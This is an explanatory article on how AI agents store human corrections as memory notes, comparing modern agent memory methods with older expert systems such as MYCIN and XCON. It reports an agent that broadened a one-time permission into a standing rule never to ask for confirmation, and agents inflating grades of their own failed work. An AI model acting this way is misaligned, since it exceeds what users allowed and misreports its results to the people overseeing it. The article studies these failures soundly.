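# Do the lessons AI agents draw from human corrections generalize or ossify?

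## How a correction becomes a stored lesson

A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text, choose actions. The model writes a request to run a command, edit a file or query a database. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses its next step. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents in its 2025 guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

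People often correct the agents they work with, and many agents can now save a correction as a written note and reread it in later sessions. The note may generalize, improving the agent's work on tasks that nobody has corrected yet. It may also ossify, becoming a rule that fits only one past situation or staying in force after it has become wrong. Researchers disagree about what an agent should write down so that its notes generalize rather than ossify.

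### Why an agent starts from zero

A model's output depends on its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its context window, which is the text in front of it at that moment. The weights of a deployed agent normally stay fixed. A company could in principle retrain the model on each day's corrections, but Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) point out in *Learning on the Job* that this would require training infrastructure and a new safety evaluation for every update, and would risk the model losing old skills as it learns new ones. A new session starts without the previous day's conversation, so yesterday's correction can affect today's work only if something puts it back into the context window.

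A memory store can carry a correction from one session to the next. It is text that the program saves and later puts back into the model's input, in whole or in part. This changes what the model reads without changing the network itself, much as a temporary worker who remembers nothing of last week might still do the job from a predecessor's notes.

Keeping every past session in full does not work in general, because context windows are limited and Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the text in the window grows. A person or a program has to select from past sessions or compress them.

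Records of real use suggest that the same trouble comes back. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions between developers and programming agents, looking for points where a developer visibly objected to what the agent had done. If a session contained at least one objection, the probability that the next session in the same project would contain one was 0.519, compared with 0.336 if it contained none. Some of that difference probably comes from difficult projects, which would produce trouble in every session whatever the agent kept from the last one.

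### From correction to later action

A correction is a person's statement that the agent did something wrong or should do it differently. An episode is the raw record of the task around that correction, including the request, actions, results and feedback; many papers call it a trajectory. A lesson is a general statement that the agent may write from one or more episodes and store for later use. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sharply separates episodes from lessons, because a program can keep raw episodes without ever writing a lesson. Consolidation is the step in which the model rewrites stored episodes, or earlier lessons, into shorter and more general text.

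Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs through the whole chain in a commercial product. Its documentation, as of November 2026, describes notes that the agent writes for itself. One of the four kinds, "feedback", holds a user's corrections and the approaches that the user has confirmed. The agent does not write a note in every session. It saves what seems useful for a future conversation and skips what it could work out from the code. The notes are plain text files, and the user can edit or delete them. At the start of each conversation the program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever limit comes first, and the agent opens the longer notes behind the index only when a task seems to call for them. (Developers also write standing instruction files of their own, such as AGENTS.md, to avoid repeating the same rules in each session, as Chatlatanagulchai,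 Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, describe.)

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, writes its memories in the background after a conversation has been idle for a while, according to the *Memories* page of its documentation. In Tablan and colleagues' system, the agent searches its stored lessons during the task. Each lesson includes a sample question, phrased as a future agent might ask it, so that a search can find the lesson when it is relevant.

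The most delicate step is deciding, before anything is stored, how long and where a correction should apply. A user who writes "clean up the temporary files" might mean just today, throughout this project, or always. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this decision explicitly. When a message looks like a correction, a background program reads the recent conversation to infer what the user meant, then decides whether the requirement should persist and where it applies. It discards instructions that concern only the current task, and it does not activate a rule whose meaning or scope remains unclear. For the rest, it records the behavior the user wants, with any conditions and exceptions, and compares this with the rules already stored. In later tasks, the system selects the rules that seem relevant and adds a reminder that the user's current instructions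 take precedence.

An agent may not follow a lesson even when it is well written and in the context window. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that the model treats notes as context, not enforced configuration, and that anything that must happen every time belongs in a hook, a command the program runs regardless of what the model decides. OpenAI likewise advises teams not to rely on memories alone for rules that must always apply. The logs in Tang and colleagues' data give this advice some support. The most common cause of breakdowns, at 36%, was an agent's failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received.

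### Who or what told the agent it was wrong

A person's correction is only one source of feedback, and most research on agent memory uses something else.

People correct agents often. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 programming sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. In the sessions with Claude Code, users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, or about half if interruptions while the agent was working are included. Baumann and colleagues sort the pushback into corrections, rejections and reports of failure. The type matters for learning because a correction such as "Give the amounts in euros" states the desired behavior, while a rejection such as "No, not like that" gives an agent almost nothing to store.

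A measured outcome, such as whether a program passes its tests or a database ends up in the correct state, is a different signal. It can be very reliable but provide very little information. Tablan and colleagues compared two versions of this signal on 97 simulated banking tasks, each of which the agent attempted four times. In the first, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, so after a failure it could record what to avoid but not what would have been right. In the second, it also received the full sequence of correct actions after each failure. With Mistral Large, an open-weights model, the success rate was 1.6 times that of the same agent without memory in the first condition and 2.6 times in the second.

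The paper calls those sequences corrections, but they came from the benchmark and were always complete and correct. A user's remark is usually shorter and leaves more unspecified. The agent also repeated the same tasks, so much of the gain may come from lessons that fit tasks it had already seen.

Many deployed agents get no such verdict. Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, because an agent without a signal of success cannot tell a useful lesson from a misleading one. A common substitute is for the agent or another model to judge whether the task went well. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, show why this is the weakest of the three sources. In their experiments, models graded incorrect episodes too highly. The grade was stored in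 memory with the episode, and on a similar task the agent treated the old mistake as a precedent that had worked.

Self-graded memory still helped slightly on a benchmark of database queries. The agent answered 52.4% correctly without memory and 54.0% with memory it had graded itself. A method that lowered the inflated grades, without access to the right answers, raised accuracy to 56.9%.

Asgari and colleagues survey earlier methods and find that most rely on success in the environment, unit tests or a benchmark's labels, while some use a model's assessment. Zhang and colleagues supply correct solutions in several of their experiments. Zhou and colleagues come closest to using real corrections, with a diagnostic test built from 32 long transcripts of people working with programming agents. But the test has only 19 tasks, and their larger experiments use simulated users, which are models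 that follow a written profile of preferences. Such studies can still show how lessons decay or whether an agent follows them. They reveal much less about how well an agent works out what a person meant, because a test result has no intended scope for the agent to misread.

### One correction, five later tasks

Suppose an agent prepares financial documents and gives amounts in dollars by default. It writes a quarterly report for a French client, and its user replies, "give the amounts in euros". The agent then gets five more tasks. It should use euros in the same client's next report, a report for another French client and a report for a German client. The other two tasks, a report for a US client and a US tax filing for the first French client, should be in dollars.

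The agent could store any of several lessons. Each row of the table assumes that the agent follows the lesson exactly as written and uses dollars wherever the lesson doesn't apply.

| Stored lesson: use euros for… | Same client, next report | Another French client | German client | US client | US tax filing, first client | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no lesson) | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | 2 of 5 |
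| this client's quarterly reports | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | 3 of 5 |
| French clients | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | 3 of 5 |
| clients in euro countries | right | right | right | right | wrong | 4 of 5 |
| everything ("always euros") | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | 3 of 5 |

The row without a lesson is the no-memory baseline, which is how the same agent performs on the same tasks with an empty memory store. A lesson transfers when it improves behavior on tasks other than the one it came from. All four lessons beat the baseline, so each transfers to some degree.

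"This client's quarterly reports" is overfitted, because the lesson is tied to the particular client and document in its source episode and so doesn't help with two similar tasks. "Always euros" is overgeneralized, because the agent applies it beyond the scope of the correction, the set of situations in which the user meant it to hold. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) defines this idea formally by comparing the situations an interaction justifies with those a note covers and those in which the agent acts on it. The paper also gives a real example in which a user told an agent "go ahead, no need to check with me" during a routine clean-up of files, and the agent's note became a standing rule not to ask for confirmation before acting.

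Three of the lessons score 3 of 5 despite making opposite mistakes. The narrow lesson fixes one of the baseline's errors and introduces none. "Always euros" fixes three errors but spoils two documents that the agent would have got right without memory. "French clients" is both too narrow, because it misses the German client, and too broad, because it puts the tax filing into euros.

The choice of test tasks matters just as much. The lesson "always euros" would get a perfect score if tested only on the three euro reports, and zero if tested only on the two dollar documents. An agent with no stored lessons would get both dollar documents right.

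"Give the amounts in euros" is compatible with every lesson in the table, so the agent can't identify the best one from that sentence alone. The source episode had many features (this client, a French company, a country in the euro area, a quarterly report), and the user did not say which one mattered. To get all five tasks right, the agent would need an exception for US tax filings, which appears in neither the correction nor the episode. It might supply the exception from general knowledge, wait for a further correction, or ask. However, Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

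Over time, a lesson can also become entrenched, meaning it stays in force despite being wrong or outdated, because it is hard to change or because it shapes the evidence the agent uses to judge it. Suppose the agent has stored "always euros" and sends the US client a report in euros, and nobody complains. The agent counts the report as a success and keeps it as a precedent. When it later checks which currency its reports normally use, it finds a series of euro reports that its own rule produced. A lesson that was right at first can also become entrenched, for instance if the French client moves its accounts to dollars and the old note stays in the store.

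Given this gap between a correction and its scope, there are four views on what an agent should store. Advocates of distillation want the agent to write general rules, because a rule such as "clients in euro countries" covers tasks that no one has corrected yet. Skeptics warn that rules which look sensible one at a time can pile up into a collection that nobody can safely change, and they cite expert systems, earlier programs that held specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. Advocates of ripple-down rules, a method from the same tradition, would store each correction as an exception to the rule that gave the wrong answer. The tax filing could then change how the agent handles tax filings without affecting the reports. Advocates of case-based reasoning would keep the episodes themselves and judge how similar the French report is to a new task only when that task arrives.

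## The case for distilling experience into written rules

The case for having agents distill their experience into general rules depends on four premises, most of which are claims about models and tasks that experiments can test.

### Four premises

An agent's history grows with every task while its context window stays the same size. This is a weak argument for rules, because a program can keep every episode on disk and load only the one or two that resemble the current task. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds that raw episodes are often too long and noisy to help with a new task. If rules work better than well-chosen episodes, it must be because they leave out this noise.

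Written rules also help only when the patterns they describe recur. A client's country will matter again in the next report, but the cause of one strange server crash may never come back, in which case a rule about it would only take up space. Some kinds of work repeat more than others, so no single experiment can settle for all agents whether patterns recur enough.

The model must then be able to state the pattern and when it holds, including the exception for US tax filings in the euro example. This premise is also empirical and is the most disputed of the four.

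Finally, people can read and edit written rules. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpeL*, count this among the strengths of their system, since a user can inspect, change or delete a rule, which is hard to do with something a network has absorbed into its weights. They measured how well the agent did its tasks, but not whether people would check a list of several hundred rules and spot a bad one.

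If all four premises hold, distilling rules has an advantage over storing old episodes. The agent generalizes once, right after the feedback, when it can see what went wrong. An agent that keeps only episodes has to work out in every later task which features of those episodes mattered.

### From notes for a retry to rules for new tasks

Early versions of the idea aimed to help an agent retry the same task, not to prepare it for new ones. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built an agent that attempts a task, finds out whether it failed, writes a short reflection on the failure and tries again. The program keeps only the last one to three reflections. In ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text, the agent once failed to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It wrote that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first next time, and its second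 attempt succeeded.

That reflection is overfitted and would be useless in another house, but this does no harm as long as the agent reuses it only for the same task in the same room.

With reflections, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks over 12 rounds of retries. The feedback was crude. A hand-written check counted an attempt as a failure if the agent kept repeating an action to no effect or took more than 30 actions. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages, the program told the agent whether its answer matched the correct one. Shinn and colleagues also tested an agent on HotpotQA that only saw its last attempt again. Adding a written reflection raised that agent's score by 8 percentage points, which is early evidence that a written lesson can be more useful than the raw record.

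Reflection without good feedback lowered the agent's success rate on programming problems. On 50 hard problems in Rust, the agent improved from 60% to 68% by writing and running its own tests and reflecting on the failures. When the researchers removed the tests but kept the reflections, the rate fell to 52%, because the agent could no longer tell when its program was already right and kept changing it. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the agent wrote no helpful reflections, and the researchers stopped after four rounds without improvement.

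ExpeL, published five months after Reflexion, carried lessons over to tasks the agent had never seen. The agent first practices on a set of training tasks, with retries and feedback from the benchmark on which attempts succeeded. A model then builds a list of rules by reading either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task or a batch of successes from different tasks. It can add a rule, edit one, or vote one up or down. A new rule starts with a score of two. Edits and upvotes raise the score, downvotes lower it, and the program deletes the rule at zero. The voting matters because even a successful attempt may contain bad habits, so one attempt is not enough evidence to keep a rule.

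In the test, the agent had one attempt at each new task, with the whole list of rules and a few successful episodes from similar tasks in its context. It succeeded on 39% of HotpotQA tasks and 59% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 28% and 40% for a standard agent that had not practiced.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the rules and the episodes separately. On HotpotQA, rules alone gave 36% and episodes alone 31%. On ALFWorld, episodes did better, with 55% against 50% for rules. The researchers' explanation is that answering varied questions calls for general guidelines, while household tasks depend on specific sequences of actions that an agent can copy from an example. The premise that patterns recur therefore holds for both benchmarks, but a general rule is not always the best way to capture the patterns in household tasks. ExpeL did better with rules and episodes together than with either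 alone, which supports adding rules to episodes more than replacing episodes with rules.

In a further test, GPT-4 adapted the HotpotQA rules to a different kind of task, FEVER, in which an agent checks factual claims. The agent's success rate rose from 63% to 70%, or to 65% when GPT-4 had no examples of the new task to work from. The two benchmarks are similar, since the agent searches Wikipedia with the same tool in both.

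The quality of the rules depended on who wrote them. The agent scored 39% on HotpotQA with rules written by GPT-4, but only 32% with rules written by GPT-3.5 or with rules the researchers wrote by hand after studying the agent's mistakes. (On SkillsBench, a later and broader benchmark, people's instructions did far better than the agents' own.) ExpeL's prompt also instructed the model to make all rules generally applicable and not to mention the attempts behind them. This works against overfitting, but it also pushes the model to leave out details that might have shown where a rule stops applying, such as the fact that the client was French.

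ReasoningBank collects lessons as the agent works through a series of tasks, without a separate practice phase or the benchmark's scores. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded and writes up to three short items, either strategies that worked or warnings drawn from a failure. When a new task arrives, the program finds the most similar earlier task and adds its items to the agent's instructions. It never merges or deletes items.

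Ouyang and colleagues compared ReasoningBank with Synapse, an earlier method that stores raw episodes, using the same procedure for searching and storing in both. On 684 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, an agent using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 40.5% without memory, 42.1% with Synapse and 48.8% with ReasoningBank. Most of ReasoningBank's lead did not depend on learning from failures, which Synapse normally leaves out. On the shopping tasks, ReasoningBank reached 46.5% with successes alone, against 40.6% for Synapse. Adding failures raised ReasoningBank to 49.7% and Synapse to only 41.7%. This is good evidence for the claim about noise, at least for agents that see a single past episode at a time.

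The feedback in these experiments was weak, as the judging model agreed with the true outcome in 72.7% of the shopping tasks. But the agent's success rate hardly changed across simulated judges that were 70% to 90% accurate. This is more reassuring than the inflated grades that Asadolahi and colleagues found.

The evidence for transfer to less similar tasks is thin. Ouyang and colleagues stress the gains on tasks that span several websites, but WebArena has only 29 of these, and the improvement with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 10.3% to 13.8%, amounts to one more completed task. In unfamiliar domains on Mind2Web, another web benchmark, the agent chose the right page element 40.6% of the time, up from 35.8%, and completed 1.6% of whole tasks, up from 1.0%.

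### ACE: adding items instead of rewriting the text

ExpeL and ReasoningBank both ask the model for concise rules. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) think this is a mistake, and in *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE) they describe two ways it goes wrong.

Methods that repeatedly refine a prompt tend to drift toward short, generic instructions, a problem called brevity bias. In one cited example, a method for generating software tests kept producing near-identical prompts such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". Such prompts leave out the details about tools and common errors that an agent could not have guessed.

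Context collapse is more sudden. When a model has to rewrite all its notes at every step, it may at some point compress them into a much shorter text and lose most of their content. Zhang, Hu and colleagues observed this in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system that works this way, on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps such as email and payments. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. One step later the notes had shrunk to 122 tokens and accuracy had dropped to 57.1%. The same agent scored 63.7% without any notes, so it did worse with the collapsed notes than with none. This single case shows that collapse can happen, but not how often.

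ACE keeps its lessons in a "playbook", a list of separate items. Each has an identifier and two counters, one for how often the item helped and one for how often it did harm. An update has four steps:

1. The Generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context and marks which items were useful and which misled it.
2. The Reflector reads the attempt, along with any feedback, and works out what went right or wrong. It can refine its analysis over several rounds.
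3. The Curator turns the analysis into a few short additions to the playbook.
4. Ordinary program code, with no model involved, merges the additions into the list. It appends new items, updates the counters of old ones and removes near-duplicates.

In the main experiments, the same model plays all three roles. After the correction about euros, the Curator would write one item about currencies and leave an older item about date formats word for word. No model ever summarizes the whole playbook, so older items aren't lost that way.

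Updating the playbook through small additions accounts for much of ACE's success. On AppWorld's easier set of test tasks, an agent based on the open-weights model DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 53.3% without a playbook. A version of ACE that rewrote the whole playbook reached 56.9%, and the normal version reached 70.3%.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested ACE in two settings. In the offline setting, the agent builds its playbook on training tasks and is then tested on held-out tasks. In the online setting, it attempts each test task and learns from it before starting the next. The table gives success rates in percent for DeepSeek-V3.1, with and without the benchmark's correct answers given to the Reflector. The AppWorld figure is the average of four success rates from easier and harder tasks. In FiNER, the model labels figures in company filings with one of 139 categories, and in Formula, it does financial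 calculations.

| Test | No playbook | ACE with correct answers | ACE without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, offline | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
| FiNER, offline | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 |
| FiNER, online | 70.7 | 76.7 | 67.3 |
| Formula, offline | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 |
| Formula, online | 67.5 | 76.5 | 78.5 |

The rival methods scored much lower on AppWorld. GEPA, which searches for a better prompt by rewriting and testing complete prompts, scored 46.4% offline. Filling the context with worked examples gave 46.0%, but these were not the agent's own episodes. Other researchers later made the comparison with those. In the online setting, ACE scored 59.5% when it started with a playbook built offline and 56.1% when it started without one, while Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 51.9%.

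On AppWorld, an agent without the correct answers still sees whether its code ran or crashed, and this feedback was nearly as good as having the answers. FiNER offers no comparable signal, and without the answers, the offline gain almost vanished and the online agent ended up below its starting point. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that misleading signals can pollute the playbook in such cases. None of these experiments included corrections from a user.

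Occasional bad lessons did little harm when the rest of the feedback was good. In another FiNER test, the researchers replaced the Reflector at regular intervals with one instructed to give harmful advice. When they did this at every fifth step, accuracy was still 76.1%. Accuracy fell below the 70.7% that the model scored without a playbook only when they did it at every step.

ACE's playbook more than doubled the text that the model read per AppWorld task, from about 172,000 tokens to 366,000. Zhang, Hu and colleagues say that providers can store and reuse the processed form of text that stays the same between requests, which cut the cost of input by 82.6% in their test with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They also argue that models, unlike people, work better from long, detailed notes and can pick out what matters, though a few brief instructions are often enough for work like HotpotQA's questions.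 On this version of the view, an agent should distill its experience because lessons are more useful than raw records, whether or not they save space.

### Training a model to curate

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *SkillOS* that a model can learn the skill of curating what it stores. This responds to a possible objection to ExpeL, ReasoningBank and ACE, that models are bad curators and better prompts will not change this. Those three systems prompt a model to decide what to store but do not train it for the task.

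SkillOS separates the agent into two models. The executor does the tasks, and the curator maintains a collection of "skills", text files that each have a name, a description of when to use the skill, and instructions. After every task, the curator reads the episode and may insert, update or delete skills. SkillOS trains only the curator, using reinforcement learning, which makes behavior more likely when it leads to a high reward.

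The difficulty is that nobody can tell whether a skill is good at the moment the curator writes it. Its value appears only in later tasks. SkillOS therefore trains on groups of related tasks, ten at a time for ALFWorld. Each group starts with an empty collection, the curator edits it after every task, and the reward depends on how the executor does from the second task on:

reward = success on later tasks + 1.0 × valid edits + 0.1 × quality + 0.05 × brevity

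"Success on later tasks" is the fraction of the remaining nine that the executor completes. "Valid edits" is the share of the curator's commands that the program could carry out. Another model grades the quality of the skills. Brevity is 1 minus the ratio of the collection's length to the length of the text the curator had read, which discourages the curator from copying whole episodes. The system runs each group eight times, with different edits each time, and adjusts the curator's weights to favor the runs that scored above the group's average.

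The next table shows ALFWorld success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. The untrained and trained curators are both Qwen3-8B, a small open-weights model.

| Executor | No memory | Untrained curator | Gemini 2.5 Pro as curator | Trained curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9 | 53.1 | 50.7 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.5 | 59.8 | 63.6 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.4 | 70.7 | 79.3 | 80.2 |

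Training improved the curator's results by 8 to 10 points, even with executors that were not used in training. On a set of mathematics and science questions with the small executor, the untrained curator slightly lowered accuracy, from 69.6% to 68.9%. The critics were right about the untrained curator in that case, but the trained one raised accuracy to 73.8%.

A more capable model was not always a better curator. With the smallest executor, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote less useful skills than the untrained Qwen3-8B did. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the executor was too weak to use Gemini's skills well. When Gemini was also the executor, its skills worked almost as well as the trained curator's, and the gap was smaller than the variation between runs.

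Early in training, the curator almost always inserted new skills, but later it spent more of its edits revising old ones. Its early additions were mostly general tips, while later skills more often included instructions on what to do after a failure and when to depart from the usual procedure. This gives some support to the premise that models can state the conditions of a rule, but it rests on the researchers' reading of the skills, not on a test of whether the conditions were right.

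SkillOS rewards brevity, while ACE treats it as a danger. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because SkillOS gives the brevity reward little weight. Removing that reward lowered success on ALFWorld only from 61.2% to 60.0%, well within the variation between runs.

The method needs related tasks, and the training is designed to provide them. For ALFWorld, the researchers grouped tasks by the benchmark's six types, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. When they ordered the tasks randomly instead, the success rate was 57.3%. A real user's requests may not come in related groups.

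The curator again gets feedback on whole tasks. The executor model judges from the finished episode whether the task succeeded, so no one has to supply correct answers. This trains the curator to write whatever helps later tasks pass that check. It would learn to handle the correction about euros well only if the check compared the currency in later reports with the one each client should get.

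## The warning from expert systems whose rules became hard to maintain

The agents in these experiments collected rules over a limited series of benchmark tasks. Nobody ran them for years while their tasks changed, so the results can't show whether such rules would stay manageable. Expert systems have a longer record, which skeptics of distillation cite as a warning.

*Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) defines an expert system as a program that applies substantial knowledge of a specific field to solve problems. Many expert systems store that knowledge as production rules, which link one or more conditions to an action. An example is "if the client is in a euro country, give the amounts in euros". The program carries out the action when the conditions hold. The action often adds a new fact, which may then satisfy the conditions of other rules.

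### Correcting MYCIN one rule at a time

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended drugs. Randall Davis built a companion program, TEIRESIAS, so that physicians could correct MYCIN themselves. *Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980) reproduces a TEIRESIAS session chosen to show many of the program's features at once.

MYCIN had named two likely bacteria, and the physician objected to one of them, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. TEIRESIAS then guided the search for the error:

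1. It displayed Rule 184, which had produced the conclusion. Under this rule, an organism of unknown category with a certain shape, staining and use of oxygen might be *Pseudomonas*. The physician accepted the rule but thought MYCIN should have known the category, a family of bacteria called Enterobacteriaceae.
2. It displayed two rules that could have established the category. The physician considered both correct and agreed that neither applied to this patient, so a rule was missing.
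3. The physician typed in a new rule, Rule 383. If the patient had a certain type of bloodstream infection and the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, there was strong evidence for Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS at first misread this, but it restated the rule in English and let the physician fix it.
4. It compared the new rule with similar ones and found that most of them also mentioned where the organism had entered the body. It proposed adding the digestive tract as a condition, and the physician agreed.
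5. It asked why the physician had added the rule, stored the answer and reran the patient's case.

Once MYCIN knows the category, Rule 184 no longer applies, which removes its support for *Pseudomonas*.

TEIRESIAS was an early system for turning corrections into stored lessons, and it had more checks than most current agents have. ExpeL, ReasoningBank and ACE all add rules without first showing a person their interpretation of the feedback. TEIRESIAS also required the physician to give a reason for the rule, because experts on the project had sometimes found old rules that seemed to make little sense and wondered why anyone had added them.

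The fourth step is less reassuring. TEIRESIAS suggested the digestive tract as a condition because that was where the organism had entered this patient. The condition may have been medically sensible, or it may have overfitted the rule to one case, and the physician could not find out which by rerunning that case.

MYCIN's developers had a better test. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter on how they built the program, says that after changing the rules they could run a library of old cases overnight and get a record of every case in which the advice had changed. The chapter also reports that the specialists working with the team never routinely used the whole of TEIRESIAS. The developers still considered TEIRESIAS a highly successful experiment, but it did not show whether busy physicians would have maintained MYCIN this way.

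### How a local fix changes a distant result

MYCIN's developers had assumed that an expert could always add a rule without examining the others, but they had to qualify this assumption. Some experts wrote better-judged rules after seeing similar ones, and an expert sometimes needed to understand how the system would use a rule before writing it.

Rules depend on one another because the conclusion of one can be a condition of another. Suppose that an expert system prepares documents for the French client in the euro example, and that it contains these two rules:

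1. If the client's region is Europe, give the amounts in its quarterly reports in euros.
2. If the client's region is Europe, leave the US tax forms out of its annual filing.

The program has no region on record for the client, so the quarterly report comes out in dollars and the user complains. A maintainer adds a third rule:

3. If the client's head office is in France, its region is Europe.

The next quarterly report is in euros, and the old one is also correct when the maintainer reruns it. Months later, the program prepares the client's US tax filing without the forms it would have included before the fix. Each rule looks sensible on its own. Rule 2 was harmless while no client listed under Europe owed US tax, and a maintainer thinking about currencies had no reason to look at it.

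MYCIN's new rule, Rule 383, could have a similar effect. It fixes the diagnosis by switching off Rule 184, and it will switch off that rule for every later patient who meets its conditions, including any who do have *Pseudomonas*.

### XCON: useful, and harder to change every year

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, had this problem with thousands of rules. Customers chose the parts of their VAX computers from a large catalog, and some orders lacked an essential part or included parts that didn't work together. DEC's expert system XCON, which began as a research program called R1 at Carnegie Mellon University, completed the orders and worked out where each part should go.

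DEC had already failed three times to automate this work. Bobrow and colleagues at least partly blamed conventional programming, which made it hard to see how pieces of the program interacted and to change them as the company learned more. Rules were supposed to make maintenance easier.

XCON had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980. In *R1 And Beyond*, an account of working with AI at DEC, Polit recalls that the company's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over maintaining the system. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

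After seven years, XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) describes its performance as satisfactory but reports that it was becoming increasingly difficult to change. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) calls the maintenance problem a "nightmare".

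These figures, which skeptics often cite as evidence against rules, reflect two causes. One is that DEC kept bringing out new products, and any program that did XCON's job would have had to be updated for them. AT&T also faced this problem with a program for configuring telephone equipment, which relied mainly on structured descriptions of the products and made only limited use of rules. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues report that some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's, whose rate of change they put at 40% to 50% a year. They found their program easier to maintain than a collection of production rules, but they still had to update it as the products changed.

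The other cause is the rules themselves, including how they interact. Bobrow and colleagues break down 2,500 rules that DEC had added to the original system by 1986. About 35% dealt with new types of computer and 15% with new tasks, such as laying out cables. The other half refined work that XCON was already supposed to do. Many of these refinements were probably ordinary corrections, since the prototype made so many mistakes that DEC almost canceled the project three times. But the maintainers sometimes had to redesign a whole set of rules because of how it interacted with earlier ones.

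Rules can keep changing even when their subject is stable. *Knowledge maintenance* (Menzies, 1999) cites an expert system developed by Peter Compton and colleagues for which there was "always one further important addition". None of these accounts measures how much of XCON's maintenance work came from interactions and how much from new products, so the evidence that XCON became harder to change is stronger than the evidence for why it did.

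DEC responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and rewriting XCON in it. Yen and colleagues explain that the old rules were hard to understand and modify because nobody had properly specified what each one was for. Bachant (1988), in *RIME*, describes the new language as a method to help engineers design such a system, and acknowledges that people's understanding of XCON's task seemed incomplete even though the program performed it well every day. A test of performance alone would not have revealed this, and most experiments on agent memory measure performance.

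### Rules without their reasons

MYCIN was much smaller than XCON and its subject changed more slowly, yet people who had not written its rules also had difficulty changing them, as Clancey (1982) reports in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*. He also reports that the rules were unsuitable for other uses such as teaching. Clancey found this out by building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students using MYCIN's rules. He had expected the job to be straightforward because the rules had worked well for diagnosis.

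*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey's revised version of the study, traces the difficulty to information missing from the rules. One rule barred MYCIN from prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight, but it left out the reason, which is that the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows the reason can decide to break the rule when an infection threatens a child's life, but MYCIN had no way to make that judgment.

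Missing reasons also make rules risky to edit. Another of MYCIN's rules links alcoholism to certain kinds of meningitis, but only if the patient is over 17. The age limit keeps the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, and has nothing to do with how the disease develops. In the rule base it looks just like the age limit for tetracycline, which protects children from harm, so a newcomer can't tell from the rules which of the two is safe to change.

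Clancey and colleagues later reorganized MYCIN's knowledge in a new program, NEOMYCIN. They needed many hours with the people who wrote the original rules to work out what the rules were for. This is one team's experience and not a controlled comparison, but it shows how much of the information needed to modify MYCIN existed only in people's memories.

When asked for reasons, physicians often couldn't explain why a rule they believed and followed was correct, or explained it only slowly and tentatively. Some of the reasons they did give are of little use to a later reader. In the TEIRESIAS session, the physician explained that MYCIN had failed to identify the category, which let Rule 184 reach a wrong conclusion. That explanation records which error the new rule was meant to fix, but not why the patient's condition pointed to Enterobacteriaceae.

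A lesson such as "use euros for French clients" has the same weakness. If the agent also stored "because they keep their accounts in euros", it could notice when a client moved its accounts to dollars. Without the reason, the agent has little basis for deciding whether to follow the rule.

### Justifications that depend on context

Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, traced the problems of maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute in Sydney, to the way experts explain themselves. They concluded that experts justify why a decision is correct but never report how they reached it. These justifications vary markedly with the context in which someone asks for them. They are accurate and adequate in that context, but problems arise when they are used outside it.

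If the user in the euro example had to explain the correction, "because the client is French" would be a good answer if the agent had treated the client like an American one. If the agent had used Swiss francs, the user might have said "because France uses the euro". If it had put the US tax filing into euros, the user would have said that US tax forms require dollars, without mentioning the client's nationality. Each answer gives the fact that separates the right choice from the agent's mistake. The rule "French clients get euros" records the answer without the mistake that prompted it.

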